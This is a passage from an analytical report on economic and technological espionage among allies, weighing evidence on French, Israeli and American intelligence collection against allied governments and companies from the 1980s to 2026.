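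Barkhordarian traced all this the same day, went to Goldberg's apartment with colleagues and demanded the material back. Goldberg gave them papers and a blank tape, saying his attempts at copying had failed. The visitors noticed that he had packed his suitcases a week before he was due to leave, and called the police. Officers arrested him that night at San Francisco airport as he tried to board a flight to Paris. He faced eleven counts of theft and attempted theft of trade secrets.

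French diplomats took an immediate interest in the case. The consul in San Francisco asked a former president of Renaissance to persuade Barkhordarian to drop the charges, and the embassy in Washington later sent a note to the State Department. Neither attempt worked. Goldberg left jail after two weeks, when his father posted $100,000 bail in cash. After he pleaded guilty in March 1991, the court sentenced him to a year in county jail and three years of probation but suspended the sentence on condition that he do 1,000 hours of community service. By May he had permission to serve the last 400 hours in France.

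Goldberg's plea did not settle whether anyone had sent him. The French government paid him throughout his stay under the foreign ministry program, and his monthly reports covered Renaissance's products, processes and plans. His previous American employer, MUST Software, was a subsidiary of Thomson-CSF, part of the largely state-owned Thomson group. Nolan, who begins with the maxim that there is "no such thing as a coincidence", infers from these links that the theft was tied to the French state.

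This evidence is weaker than Nolan suggests. The pay and the reports came with the program, so an honest participant would have had them too. The job at MUST explains Goldberg's experience and his recommendation. None of this shows that anyone asked him for the source code or was waiting for it in Paris, and Nolan does not say what Thomson would have done with banking software. Goldberg may simply have wanted the code for his own career. The diplomats' efforts to have the charges dropped are more suggestive, though consulates often help citizens in trouble.

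The monthly reports matter whether or not he acted alone, because a government that pays engineers to describe their foreign employers' technology is collecting economic intelligence, even if none of them steals anything. Statewatch's *France*, which summarizes an article in the magazine Covert Action, directly links the DGSE to a similar scheme in which graduate students could defer military service if they found jobs with high-technology American firms. This second-hand account dates from late 1993, when stories about French spying were circulating widely.

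### French denials and Silberzahn's admission

As in Goldberg's case, the French government denied involvement with six Frenchmen who toured the United States in the spring of 1991, posing as engineers interested in protecting nuclear installations. American officials told The Christian Science Monitor that the six were seeking information about stealth aircraft. The Congressional Record's *Countering Industrial Espionage in the Post-Cold-War Era* (1992) quotes a newspaper article by Peter Schweizer, who wrote *Friendly Spies*, that describes a French attempt to steal stealth technology from Lockheed, but places it in the fall. The two accounts may describe separate operations, or the same one with a wrong date in one account.

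Other stories grew as people repeated them. The Wall Street Journal reported that a guard in Houston saw two men throw bags of trash from an executive's home into a van, and that the license plate led to the French consulate. The consul general, Bernard Guillet, said that he and an assistant had collected grass cuttings to fill a hole dug for a swimming pool. The FBI found no violation of the law. Two years later, the Monitor reported that American agents had photographed the consul searching through the garbage outside several executives' homes.

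Silberzahn's interview is better evidence than any of these stories, because he ran the DGSE when the IBM ring came to light and when the list of targets was current. Karacs called his admission the first, but the General Accounting Office had reported in 1992 that another former DGSE director had publicly admitted much the same. Silberzahn's admission also made it harder to accept Senator Warner's 1993 suggestion that the spying might have been "a very low level operation" unknown to more responsible people in Paris. Silberzahn added that the secret services of all the big democracies did the same.

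Karacs attached two more specific claims to the interview, and neither is convincing. The first is the story about the Boeing 747-400's test flights that Boeing's security director had been unable to confirm. In this version, the French used stolen American eavesdropping equipment and gave the data to Airbus, which by then had perhaps the most advanced fly-by-wire controls, which work through computers. Airbus could not have learned fly-by-wire from the 747-400, because it had conventional controls and first flew in 1988, a year after Airbus's fly-by-wire A320. The flight data might have been useful in some other way.

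The second claim concerns a European victim, Siemens. In 1993 the Franco-British company GEC-Alsthom won the contract for South Korea's high-speed trains, and Germans were convinced that Siemens had made the better offer. Silberzahn said that secret services' tasks included finding out how governments award such contracts, but he did not say that the DGSE had worked on this one.

### French economic intelligence since the 1990s

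The strongest later evidence is French law. The Intelligence Act of July 2015 allows the intelligence services to use techniques such as wiretapping for several purposes, including the defense and promotion of France's major economic, industrial and scientific interests. A second act, passed that November, allows them to intercept communications abroad for the same purposes. A 1991 law on wiretaps had covered only safeguarding the country's scientific and economic potential, so promoting French interests was a new purpose.

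These acts make no exception for allies, so the prime minister can lawfully approve the interception of an allied company's messages for economic reasons. The acts do not expressly allow the services to give what they learn to a French company. The authorizations are secret, and the acts themselves do not show how often a French government uses this power.

European complaints about France are mostly opinion. In a 2009 American diplomatic cable released by WikiLeaks, Berry Smutny, the head of the German satellite maker OHB-System, called France the "evil empire" of technology theft. His company competed with French satellite makers, and his remark describes no particular operation. At most, it shows that Americans were not the only ones who suspected France.

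The public record after the mid-1990s is very thin. Nearly all the operations described here took place before 1994, and no later court case or leaked list of comparable detail has become well known. Squarcini, the former domestic intelligence chief, said in 2013 that France spied on the United States too, but he gave no example. The DGSE may have cut back its work for companies or become better at hiding it. Silberzahn's justification covers fewer firms now because the state reduced its stakes in Bull and Thomson-CSF during the 1990s, but the 2015 law does not require a company to be state-owned for the services to promote its interests.

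## Israeli collection of American defense technology

Israel depends on the United States for weapons, money and intelligence far more than France ever has. By 1998 it had received more than $76 billion in American aid, over 90 percent of it for security. Israel therefore had a lot to lose by stealing from the United States, yet in the early 1980s Israeli intelligence had at least two sources among American defense employees, both of whom later pleaded guilty. The evidence that Israel also stole from American companies is weaker. It consists of an arbitration award, a few convictions for illegal exports and many accusations that no court has tested.

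The aid figure comes from *Israel's Economic Espionage in the United States* (Clarke 1998), a detailed catalog of these cases. Clarke was a foreign policy scholar at American University, but he published the article in the Journal of Palestine Studies, which has a stake in the conflict. Many of his notes cite newspapers, popular books or anonymous officials, so his claims need checking against court and government documents.

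### LAKAM

According to Clarke, Israel's defense ministry in 1960 created the office that became LAKAM to collect foreign science and technology for the country's weapons programs. According to FAS's *Lekem*, the office used open and secret sources, and some of its officers worked as science officials at Israeli diplomatic missions. These posts were useful cover because science officials have an ordinary reason to meet engineers and visit laboratories.

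LAKAM was separate from Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and few outsiders knew about it. A 1979 CIA survey of Israeli intelligence does not mention it, as Richelson (2012) points out in *The Jonathan Pollard Spy Case*. Clarke quotes the survey as evidence that LAKAM gave top priority to collecting American science, but the quotation presumably describes Israeli intelligence in general. South African officials knew more about LAKAM, having visited it in April 1976 and taken notes on its organization, activities and equipment. The Wilson Center Digital Archive holds these as *Notes on April 1976 South African Visit to Israeli Scientific and Technical Intelligence Organization* (1976).

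In 1981 Rafi Eitan, who had helped capture the Nazi war criminal Adolf Eichmann, became head of LAKAM. He had wanted to run Mossad, and Al-Monitor (2015) describes the LAKAM job as a consolation prize from Ariel Sharon, the defense minister. The article blames the Pollard affair on the ambitions and rivalries of Israel's spy chiefs.

### The Pollard affair

Jonathan Pollard, a civilian analyst in US Navy intelligence, offered to spy for Israel in June 1984. A family friend had introduced him to Aviem Sella, a celebrated Israeli fighter pilot who was studying in New York. In November Pollard traveled to Paris to meet Eitan and Joseph Yagur, LAKAM's officer at the Israeli consulate in New York, who took over as his handler. They agreed to pay him $1,500 a month and soon raised it to $2,500. These details come from the CIA's *The Jonathan Jay Pollard Espionage Case* (1987), a damage assessment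 that drew on long interviews with Pollard after his arrest.

Starting in January 1985, Pollard took documents every other Friday to the Washington apartment of an Israeli embassy secretary, where the Israelis copied them. The first delivery filled five suitcases. By November he had handed over more than 800 documents and about 1,500 daily intelligence summaries.

Pollard's supervisor became suspicious because Pollard was handling so much material on the Middle East, while his job concerned North America and the Caribbean. When investigators first questioned him on November 18, 1985, Pollard warned Yagur by telephone and lied to the investigators long enough for his handlers to leave the country. Three days later he and his wife tried to take refuge in the Israeli embassy. A security officer turned them away, and the FBI arrested them.

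Pollard pleaded guilty in June 1986 to conspiracy to commit espionage, and in return prosecutors agreed not to ask for a life sentence. He then broke the agreement by giving an unapproved interview to the journalist Wolf Blitzer. On March 4, 1987, the judge sentenced him to life in prison. His wife received two concurrent five-year terms for her part.

Little of what Pollard passed on was American technology, and the case was not economic espionage in the usual sense. Yagur wanted American intelligence about other countries. His priorities were Arab and Pakistani nuclear programs, then chemical and biological weapons, Soviet air defenses, aircraft and missiles, and the state of Arab armies. He considered political and economic intelligence less valuable. He asked for one company document, a Westinghouse study of Egyptian air defenses, but Pollard could not get it. The CIA wrote that the Israelis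 had shown no interest in American military plans, capabilities or equipment. This finding relied heavily on Pollard's account, although lie detector tests tended to support his honesty.

The damage was still considerable. Richelson explains that the stolen papers weakened America's bargaining position in intelligence exchanges with Israel. They could also have helped Israel block American spying on it, or reached Moscow through a Soviet agent in the Israeli government.

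Israel at first presented the operation as unauthorized. The *Israel Government Statement on the Pollard Affair* (1985) declared that spying on the United States "stands in total contradiction to our policy" and promised to disband LAKAM "completely and permanently". An Israeli inquiry in 1987 found no complicity by cabinet members but criticized ministers for failing to discover and stop the operation. Meanwhile, the air force had given Sella command of a major base, a post he resigned after American protests. LAKAM closed, but its work passed to Malmab, the defense ministry's security directorate. In 1998, while trying to get Pollard released, the Israeli government acknowledged that he had been LAKAM's agent.

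Several Israeli prime ministers asked for Jonathan Pollard's release. American intelligence officials opposed it so strongly that George Tenet threatened to resign as CIA director if the White House agreed. Pollard left prison on parole in November 2015, after 30 years, with a curfew and an electronic monitor. His parole ended in November 2020, and he moved to Israel the following month. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu met him at the airport, which the intelligence expert Erich Schmidt-Eenboom described to DW as "quite an insult to the Americans". *Convicted Israeli spy Jonathan Pollard to stand in 2026 Knesset election* (Jeffay, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Pollard was preparing to run for the Israeli parliament with a center-right party.

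### Cases involving technology

The strongest evidence that Israel wanted American weapons technology emerged more than two decades after Pollard's arrest. In December 2008 Ben-Ami Kadish, a retired engineer at the US Army's Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey, pleaded guilty to conspiring to act as an unregistered agent of Israel. Between 1979 and 1985 Kadish had borrowed classified documents from the arsenal's library and let an Israeli official photograph them at Kadish's home. The documents covered nuclear weapons, a modified F-15 fighter and the Patriot missile system. The same official had handled Pollard, which suggests he was Yagur. If so, Yagur's lack of interest in American equipment in the Pollard case may only mean that he was getting information about it elsewhere. The judge fined Kadish $50,000 and did not send him to prison.

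Recon/Optical is the best-known case involving a company. The Illinois firm signed a contract to supply cameras to the Israeli air force in October 1984 and stopped work in May 1986 in a dispute over money. According to Clarke, its guards caught three Israeli air force officers that year taking 50,000 pages of technical documents. He writes that the officers had been passing Recon's papers to El Op, an Israeli competitor, for at least a year. Arbitrators eventually ordered Israel to pay Recon $3 million for what they called "perfidious" illegal acts.

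If that is accurate, it is the closest thing to a verdict against Israel for stealing company secrets. However, Clarke's account cites a journalist's book, a trade newsletter and another popular book, but not the award itself. Cooper was more cautious, writing in 1996 that agents of "Country A" had "allegedly" stolen the plans of a reconnaissance system. Country A is almost certainly Israel, because Cooper also says its scientific intelligence organization paid an American government employee for classified military documents, which fits LAKAM and Pollard.

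The Israeli embassy's explanation, that this was a quarrel between a supplier and a customer, was at least partly true. The Second Circuit opinion describes real disagreements over specifications and costs, and mentions an earlier dispute in which arbitrators made another American contractor, Sperry, pay Israel $16.4 million. But a contract dispute does not rule out theft. Buying the system would have given the air force cameras, but the drawings could help an Israeli firm make its own. The US government was funding the entire Recon project through its military aid program, so any theft would have been from a supplier that American taxpayers were paying on Israel's behalf.

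Clarke adds that Recon's technology apparently went into Ofek-3, an Israeli spy satellite. His source is a book from 1992, three years before Israel launched Ofek-3, so it could contain at most a prediction that the technology would be used this way.

In May 1985 a federal grand jury charged Richard Smyth, the head of a California company called Milco, with illegally exporting about 800 krytrons to Israel. A krytron is a very fast electronic switch that can help trigger a nuclear weapon, though it has other uses, and exporting one required a license. The buyer was Heli Trading, a company owned by the Israeli businessman and Hollywood producer Arnon Milchan. Smyth fled before his trial. The authorities found him in Spain 16 years later, and an American court convicted him. Milchan said publicly in 2013 that he had spent years secretly buying technology for Israel.

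Clarke calls the exports "nuclear weapons-related espionage", which is too strong a term because Milco sold the switches and nobody had to steal a design. The conviction establishes that the exports were illegal, and Milchan's later statement makes it harder to believe that the Israeli state had no part in obtaining the switches.

Clarke's other cases vary greatly in the quality of their evidence:

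| Period | Item | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | About 200 pounds of weapons-grade uranium from a Pennsylvania plant | Alleged; official inquiries were inconclusive |
| Early 1980s | Classified blueprints of the F-16 fighter | Alleged; Clarke relies on one anonymous official |
| Mid-1980s | Cluster bomb technology | Not prosecuted; the State Department intervened |
| 1980s | Chrome plating for tank gun barrels | The American firm Napco pleaded guilty to illegal exports and paid a $750,000 fine; no Israeli faced charges |
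| 1990 | Missile defense technology | Prosecutors charged an American executive; Clarke gives no verdict |
| 1993 | Drone technology | A grand jury indicted two people; Clarke gives no verdict |

Clarke sometimes forgets these differences. He calls the uranium evidence "officially inconclusive", but a few paragraphs later says espionage solved Israel's problem of obtaining weapons-grade uranium. He also states as fact that Israel improperly acquired the drone technology, citing an indictment and a former Mossad officer's memoir.

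No well-known American conviction involves technology that Israeli officials collected after LAKAM closed. Lawrence Franklin, a Pentagon analyst convicted in the 2000s, disclosed information about American policy on Iran. Cooper's 1996 statement described Israeli collection as ongoing, but it repeated the judgment of intelligence agencies, and most of its examples are undated.

Israel has denied most of these accusations. It attributed the krytron exports to a mistake by Milco, and in 1986 it denied trying to evade the American ban on cluster bomb technology. In June 2026 it again rejected reports that it was spying on the United States. The Pollard affair does not prove any of the other accusations, but it is a reason to give such denials less weight, since Israel first called Pollard's operation unauthorized and later acknowledged him as its agent.

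### Purchasing offices and joint projects

Several of these cases involved the Israeli Purchasing Mission in New York, which bought weapons for Israel's defense ministry. Israel set it up in 1952, and by the 1990s it had about 200 staff and drew on $1.8 billion a year in American military aid. It placed liaison officers at many American defense plants. As a result, Clarke writes, its staff often knew about new technology long before senior officials in Washington did.

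Israel's method of paying suppliers also made it harder for American officials to see what the Mission was buying and from whom. For other countries receiving aid, the US government paid American manufacturers directly, but the Mission paid them itself and then claimed the money back from the Treasury. An Israeli general, Rami Dotan, exploited the aid program with an executive at General Electric to divert $40 million. The US Justice Department suspected that the money might have paid for intelligence operations in the United States, but Dotan's 1991 conviction in an Israeli court was for fraud.

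When the Justice Department wanted to act against Mission employees over illegal technology purchases, Israel asked the State Department to grant them diplomatic immunity. In 1988 the State Department granted limited immunity to most of the Mission's professional staff.

Joint research also gave Israel access to American defense technology. In one 20-month period in the late 1980s, 188 Israeli scientists visited the three main American nuclear weapons laboratories, mostly under cooperation agreements. Clarke presents these visits as a chance to collect secrets. Some visitors may have done so, but he cites no theft by any of the 188. Cooperation may also reduce the need to steal, because a partner that helps develop a missile legally learns much of what it wants to know.

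### Sympathy and the 1995 memo

Pollard volunteered largely because he wanted to help Israel. At 16 he had attended a science camp there that encouraged young American Jews to emigrate, and by his own account he had dreamed of moving since the 1967 war. His handlers encouraged these feelings. In Paris, Eitan gave him an alarming briefing on Syria's strength and held a ceremony to swear him in as an Israeli citizen. The money mattered too. Eitan promised him another $30,000 a year in a Swiss bank account, but the FBI arrested Pollard before any money reached the account. Kadish, who took only small gifts, said he too had wanted to help Israel.

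In a 1995 profile of Israel, the Defense Investigative Service, which oversaw security at American defense contractors, attributed the country's "very productive collection effort" partly to "ethnic targeting" and to "strong ethnic ties to Israel" in the United States. Abraham Foxman of the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights organization, wrote to the defense secretary that the profile "borders on anti-Semitism". Senator Arlen Specter, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, also wrote to the secretary.

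The Pentagon withdrew the memo. It accepted that Israel might have tried to exploit ethnic and religious ties, but said this did not mean Jewish Americans were more susceptible than other citizens. An intelligence service can look for recruits in an ethnic group even if the group's members are as loyal as anybody else. Clarke notes that China, Taiwan and South Korea have used the same approach, as French intelligence did with French staff at American companies.

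Dov Zakheim, a former Pentagon official and an Orthodox rabbi, said that Israel's own conduct had led the Pentagon to see it as an intelligence threat. He warned fellow Jews against calling reasonable security measures antisemitic.

In 1997 the FBI investigated David Tenenbaum, a Jewish civilian engineer at an Army tank command whose work involved contact with Israeli officers. An FBI affidavit stated that he had admitted giving classified information to every Israeli liaison officer at the command over ten years. Clarke treats this as evidence that Israeli espionage had worsened. But prosecutors never charged him, and in 2008 the Defense Department's inspector general concluded that he had faced unusual scrutiny because of his faith and ethnic background.

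Pollard's history showed that he was a risk, regardless of his religion. He had invented family and professional connections with South Africa, and the Navy had once revoked his access to its most sensitive intelligence, then restored it. The CIA's declassified lessons from his case concern background checks, polygraphs, computer security and attention to employees' behavior. Censors blacked out part of another lesson, which the agency considered specific to Pollard.

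### Why a dependent ally steals

Personal ambition may help explain why Eitan took the risk of running Pollard, but Kadish began spying two years before Eitan took over LAKAM. Cooper reported three longer-lasting Israeli motives: to develop Israel's own arms industry, to sell or trade the information for economic gain, and to use it to gain political allies and alternative sources of weapons.

These motives suggest that dependence on an ally can itself be a reason to steal, because the ally may cut off supplies. France, once Israel's main arms supplier, imposed an embargo in 1967. The United States stopped exporting cluster bombs to Israel in 1982, after Israel used them in Lebanon in violation of an agreement to keep them away from civilians. A few years later, American customs officers investigated whether Israeli agents were trying to obtain the technology to make such bombs. The investigation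 led to no charges, but the alleged plan would have made the American ban much less effective.

Israeli officials also seem to have expected little punishment. Eitan repeatedly assured Pollard that the United States would take no drastic action if it caught him. His prediction was badly wrong for Pollard but less so for Israel. A former American defense intelligence official told Clarke that "Israel can steal right and left, but we will still pump money in."

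In the American cases, Israeli collectors mostly wanted military technology, such as cameras, gun barrels and missile data. In Paris, Eitan told Pollard that Israel faced a "technological Pearl Harbor", an argument about national survival. French motives were more commercial, as the priorities in the 1993 list of targets suggest, and no French official could plausibly have argued that losing a satellite contract threatened France's survival.

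The difference is one of emphasis, because Israel's arms makers also sell abroad. Clarke writes that the drone technology let an Israeli company underbid its American competitors, and plans taken from Recon for the air force would have been just as useful to El Op's export business. He also predicted in 1998 that Israel's growing software and telecommunications industries would create demand for ordinary business secrets, including rivals' bids and customer lists, but he offered no case in which Israel had stolen them.

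## American economic intelligence on allied governments and companies

The United States spies on allied governments' economic policies and sometimes on allied companies, as several former officials have admitted. They deny that it steals to benefit American business. The denial is fairly credible for technology, since no well-known document or court case shows an American agency taking an allied company's designs and giving them to a competitor. It is less credible for contracts because, according to American press reports, officials in the 1990s used intelligence on European bidders to help American companies win at least two large orders. The current rule may still allow some of this.

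### The rule and its exceptions

President Obama put the policy in writing in January 2014, seven months after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, began to leak the agency's files. The White House's *Directive on Signals Intelligence Activities* (2014), known as PPD-28, allowed agencies to collect foreign companies' trade secrets and private commercial information only to protect the national security of the United States or a friendly country, and not "to afford a competitive advantage" to American companies. Under a footnote, looking for trade violations, sanctions violations or "government influence or direction" did not count as seeking a competitive advantage.

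In October 2022 President Biden revoked most of the directive, including the ban and the footnote, in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Partial Revocation of Presidential Policy Directive 28* (2022). He kept only a section on reviewing intelligence priorities, some general provisions and a classified annex. The White House's *Executive Order 14086* (2022), which he signed the same day, repeats the ban in nearly the same words but has no equivalent of the footnote. The NSA (2023) then issued a binding internal policy to apply the order.

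The order appears to still be in force in late 2026. An agreement that lets companies transfer personal data from the European Union to the United States depends on it. *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* (Scott, 2026) reported in May that President Trump had not rescinded the order, though European privacy advocates feared he might. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reported on November 19 that more than 3,700 organizations were using the agreement and that officials on both sides still considered it valid.

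The order permits agencies to study the "capabilities, intentions, or activities" of any foreign government to protect national security, with no exception for allies. Its definition of national security, taken from an older order on classified information, includes foreign relations as well as defense. Trade talks are part of foreign relations, so an allied trade minister is probably a permissible target.

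An agency breaks the ban on helping companies if it collects a company's secrets in order to help an American competitor, but not if it collects them for a security reason and the competitor happens to benefit. The order covers only signals intelligence, so it doesn't apply to a CIA officer who recruits an employee of a foreign company. It also mentions only American companies, although the NSA shares intelligence with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, whose companies also compete for contracts. The president can add to the list of permitted objectives, and can keep an addition secret if publishing it would endanger national security.

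A foreign company has no way to enforce the rule. The order lets people in approved countries complain to a civil liberties official and then to a special review court, but only as individuals and only about their own personal information, so Airbus could not complain that the NSA had read its bid. An individual who complains never learns whether the agencies were watching. According to Scott, the court had received two complaints by May 2026.

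### How secret intelligence reached trade officials

American negotiators were using intercepted messages long before there was a written rule. Telepolis' *COMINT Impact on International Trade* (2001), a paper by the British journalist Duncan Campbell for the European Parliament committee investigating the Echelon interception network, quotes a declassified report on a 1979 United Nations trade conference in Manila. The American delegation received daily intelligence on the other parties, including NSA intercepts, and followed meetings that excluded Americans, among them those of the European Community. The report praised American stations in Europe for "uncovering the West German fallback position" on paying for a fund to support commodity trade. The report is good evidence that Americans spied on allies to help their own negotiators, because the US government itself released it.

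The government was less sure what to do with information that could help a company. Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA at the time, recalled that one of his station chiefs had learned the bids of three foreign companies competing against an American one. When Turner asked what he had done about it, the station chief replied, "We don't have any policy on this, so I did nothing."

An American policy of gathering intelligence on foreign bribery began to emerge after a contract for a $500 million power plant at Homs, in Syria. Randall Fort, a former State Department intelligence official, said that the NSA was monitoring communications about the plant for other reasons when it found the Japanese bribing Syria. American officials warned the Syrian government not to go along with the bribery, and the American competitor got the contract. After that, Fort said, officials who came across a similar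 case would formally ask the intelligence agencies to find out more.

In 1993 the Clinton administration set up the Advocacy Center, an office in the Commerce Department that coordinates government support for American companies bidding abroad. Senator Metzenbaum had asked which companies the government should help, and the Center required bids to have more than 50 percent American content. If two American companies wanted the same contract, it helped both equally. The Commerce Department already had an office, dating from the late 1970s, that could receive secret reports from the CIA and the NSA.

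The Center's own documents did not mention help from intelligence agencies. But declassified minutes from a 1994 meeting of a government group on export contracts show that five of the 16 people present were CIA officials. One of the officials suggested listing any "primary competitors" for each project as background information. The names may have been public, but he was asking about business rivals in general, with no suggestion that they had paid bribes.

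### Radar for Brazil and airliners for Saudi Arabia

The two best-known contract cases became public in 1995, partly because American officials were eager to take credit for them. Campbell's Telepolis paper quotes the American press reports, which relied heavily on anonymous sources.

Thomson-CSF of France and Raytheon of the United States were the main competitors to sell Brazil a $1.4 billion surveillance system for the Amazon. The CIA reported that the French were offering large bribes to influential Brazilian officials. The Americans made it clear to Brazil's leaders that they knew, and President Clinton wrote a letter backing Raytheon's bid. The Americans also matched France's financing terms, relying partly on data the CIA had gathered. Raytheon won the contract.

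The financing is harder to defend than the warning about bribes. Confronting the Brazilian government fits Woolsey's account of the policy, in which American officials complain about corruption and leave the buyer to decide on merit. Using secret reports of a rival's terms to offer better loans only makes the American bid more attractive. Nothing shows that Raytheon saw those reports, but it could benefit from the loans without seeing them.

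That November, the press published transcripts of a police wiretap on which Raytheon's local representative and a senior aide to Brazil's president discussed bribing the head of the Senate finance committee. The aide and the air force minister resigned, but no one was prosecuted. A Senate inquiry delayed the start of work by three years.

The Baltimore Sun reported that the NSA had monitored a commercial satellite and intercepted every fax and call that Airbus exchanged with the Saudi government and its state airline. According to the newspaper, the messages revealed that people working for Airbus were trying to bribe an official in Saudi Arabia, and the NSA told the American officials supporting Boeing's bid. In 1994 Boeing and McDonnell Douglas, another American manufacturer, won the airliner order as part of a deal worth $6 billion. According to The Washington Post, the intelligence agencies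 had looked for "generous financing terms" as well as bribes.

American companies won both contracts after American officials received secret information about rival bidders. How much the information helped is unclear, because the officials also lobbied hard for the American bids. The alleged bribery is unproven, since the intercepts remain secret.

Woolsey said that nobody told the American bidders about the intelligence. His successor, John Deutch, gave a different impression when Senator Arlen Specter asked how policymakers notified American companies about corrupt competitors. "I think that they are fairly aggressive in that," Deutch answered. Loch Johnson, who worked for a commission on intelligence reform in the 1990s, told The Baltimore Sun that a Commerce Department official might call an executive and suggest improving a bid "a little", without revealing why. Johnson did not name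 a company that had received such help.

### The 1995 disputes with Japan and France

In June 1995 American and Japanese negotiators met in Geneva to settle a dispute over cars and car parts. The United States was threatening 100 percent tariffs on Japanese luxury cars, and the two governments reached a deal just before the deadline. The New York Times reported in October that intelligence officers had briefed the American trade representative, Mickey Kantor, and his aides every morning during the talks. The briefings drew on CIA and NSA reporting about the Japanese side, including conversations between Japanese officials and car executives.

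A better deal would have helped American carmakers and parts suppliers, but there is no public evidence that Kantor's team gave them any of the intelligence. It is also unclear whether the briefings changed the result, since both governments had strong reasons to avoid a trade war.

In February 1995, Le Monde reported that the French government had accused five Americans, most of them diplomats, of working for the CIA and had asked them to leave. They had allegedly tried to recruit French officials for information on France's position in world trade talks and its telecommunications policy. The United States called the accusations unwarranted. The story appeared two months before a presidential election, and many people in Paris suspected that the interior minister, Charles Pasqua, had used it to distract from a domestic wiretapping scandal.

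Even if the French account is right, the Americans were collecting information on government policy, and no American company is known to have received any of it. Collecting it would not have broken the American rule, but that made no difference to France.

### The NSA's interest in French export bids

In June 2015 WikiLeaks released a 2002 NSA collection order on the French economy, along with five reports on intercepted conversations. *Revealed*, by Arfi, Bredoux and colleagues, says the order called for reports on "impending French contract proposals", feasibility studies and negotiations for foreign projects worth $200 million or more, or of significant interest to the host country. It also covered how the French would finance the most important projects. The sectors included telecommunications, power generation, oil and gas, transport and healthcare. The NSA sent the order to Washington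 and to its Five Eyes partners: Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

The five reports are about policy. In 2012 the NSA listened to a senior treasury official brief the economy minister, François Baroin, on banking reform before G7 and G20 meetings. A few months later it overheard Baroin's successor, Pierre Moscovici, telling a senator that the economic situation was "worse than anyone can imagine". Another report describes a French official complaining that President Sarkozy's pessimism about a world trade agreement had put France in an awkward position. American finance and trade officials might have found this useful, though the French press was already discussing much of it.

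The order is harder to explain as a way of informing policy. An American official might want the details of a French bid to detect bribery, an unfair subsidy or a breach of sanctions. But the $200 million threshold also applied to honest bids, and a bidder's financing terms are most obviously useful to its competitors and the governments that support them.

News reports claimed more than the documents prove. The Associated Press' *WikiLeaks says NSA spied on French business* (2015) reported that the NSA had eavesdropped on all French export bids above $200 million for a decade, but the claim rests on a collection order, which shows only what the agency wanted to collect. AFP's *NSA Spied on French Economy Ministers, Top Companies* repeated a claim by the newspaper Libération that the NSA had spied on about 100 French companies. Arfi and colleagues, who had the same documents, write that the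 documents name no companies, so nobody can directly connect the spying to a lost contract. Libération may have inferred its figure from the documents' list of sectors.

### Denmark's choice of a fighter aircraft

The French order dates from long before PPD-28, but in a more recent Danish case, at least part of the alleged spying probably took place after the ban. In November 2020 the Danish broadcaster DR reported that the NSA had used a joint operation with Denmark's military intelligence service, the FE, to search for information about European defense companies. The FE tapped internet cables that crossed Denmark and let the NSA search the data.

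According to The War Zone's *NSA Spied On Denmark As It Chose Its Future Fighter Aircraft*, DR's anonymous sources said the NSA had searched for individual employees of Terma, a Danish defense company, and for communications related to Eurofighter and Saab, the makers of the Typhoon and the Gripen. Both aircraft were candidates to replace Denmark's F-16s, although the Gripen dropped out in 2014. Denmark chose Lockheed Martin's F-35 in June 2016.

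Accounts differ on when the searches took place. The War Zone dates the Terma searches to 2015 and 2016. But *The NSA tried to spy on Danish and other European targets* (2020), a close reading of the Danish reports by the specialist blog Electrospaces, says that an FE employee had already found them in 2012. It says a second FE analysis, in 2015, found the searches for the two foreign aircraft makers. If so, the Terma searches came before Obama's ban, and some of the others probably came after it.

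The searches for Terma may have produced nothing. The United States had promised not to use the system against Danish citizens and companies, and the FE had a filter to remove their data. Electrospaces points out that if the filter worked as described, it would have blocked all or nearly all of Terma's messages. The blog assumes that no such filter protected Saab or Eurofighter. The BND had similar trouble with selectors for European companies such as EADS in its partnership with the NSA.

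No government has confirmed DR's account. The FE, the NSA and the wider American intelligence community declined to comment, according to CPH Post's *Denmark allows NSA espionage via Danish cables* (2021). When a member of parliament asked about the spying, the defense minister, Bramsen (2021), replied that the government could not discuss speculation about intelligence matters. Reporters from several countries found multiple sources for a related claim, that the NSA had used the Danish cables to spy on European politicians, including Angela Merkel. This makes DR's report more believable, but does not independently confirm that the NSA searched for fighter manufacturers.

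A Danish inquiry also left open whether the NSA had searched for Saab. The FE Commission (2021) concentrated on the FE's own conduct, including whether it had unlawfully collected or passed on information about Danes. The Danish Ministry of Justice's *Undersøgelseskommissionen om FE har afgivet sin beretning* (2021) announced that the commission had found no grounds to criticize the service or its suspended staff, but the FE could have acted properly even if the NSA had searched for Saab.

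DR could not find out what the NSA wanted or how it used any results, and there is no evidence that the searches influenced Denmark's decision. Two facts weaken the obvious suspicion that they were meant to help Lockheed Martin. Boeing's Super Hornet was also in the competition, so the NSA would have been helping one American company against another unless it helped both. Terma would also be an odd target, because it made parts for the F-35 and would gain from an American victory. The United States also had military reasons to care which aircraft an ally flew and how secure a country that might receive the F-35 was. The rule allows collection for those reasons, so even proof of the searches would not show that the NSA broke it.

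### Does fighting bribery restore fair competition?

Campbell's Telepolis paper argues that Europe can lose business even if no secret report reaches an American company, because officials who learn about a European bid can lobby the buyer for the American bidder. Campbell put the possible loss to Europe at between $13 billion and $145 billion. The lower figure is roughly the value of contracts in which the press had alleged that intelligence played a role, and the higher one is the American government's estimate of the business it had saved from foreign bribery. Neither figure measures how much business American companies won through spying, because they might have won many of the contracts without it. Campbell admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

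Campbell's stronger point is that American officials defined unfair competition broadly. In 1992, CIA director Robert Gates told Congress that the agencies needed to understand subsidies, "government-to-government lobbying" and schemes to promote exports. Most governments do these things, and the Advocacy Center existed to lobby foreign governments and promote exports. A secret Commerce Department study reportedly identified bribery from cases in which an American company had lost despite offering a better product at a lower price. But a buyer might reject such an offer for political reasons, or because the American company had misjudged what the buyer wanted.

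American officials reply, as Woolsey did, that exposing bribery restores fair competition. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, told Congress in 2000 that when his agency learned of foreign bribery, it informed other agencies, which would "see if they can assist an American company". European bribery was a real problem. Arfi and colleagues mention that the French company Alstom later paid a large American fine over power station sales in Indonesia.

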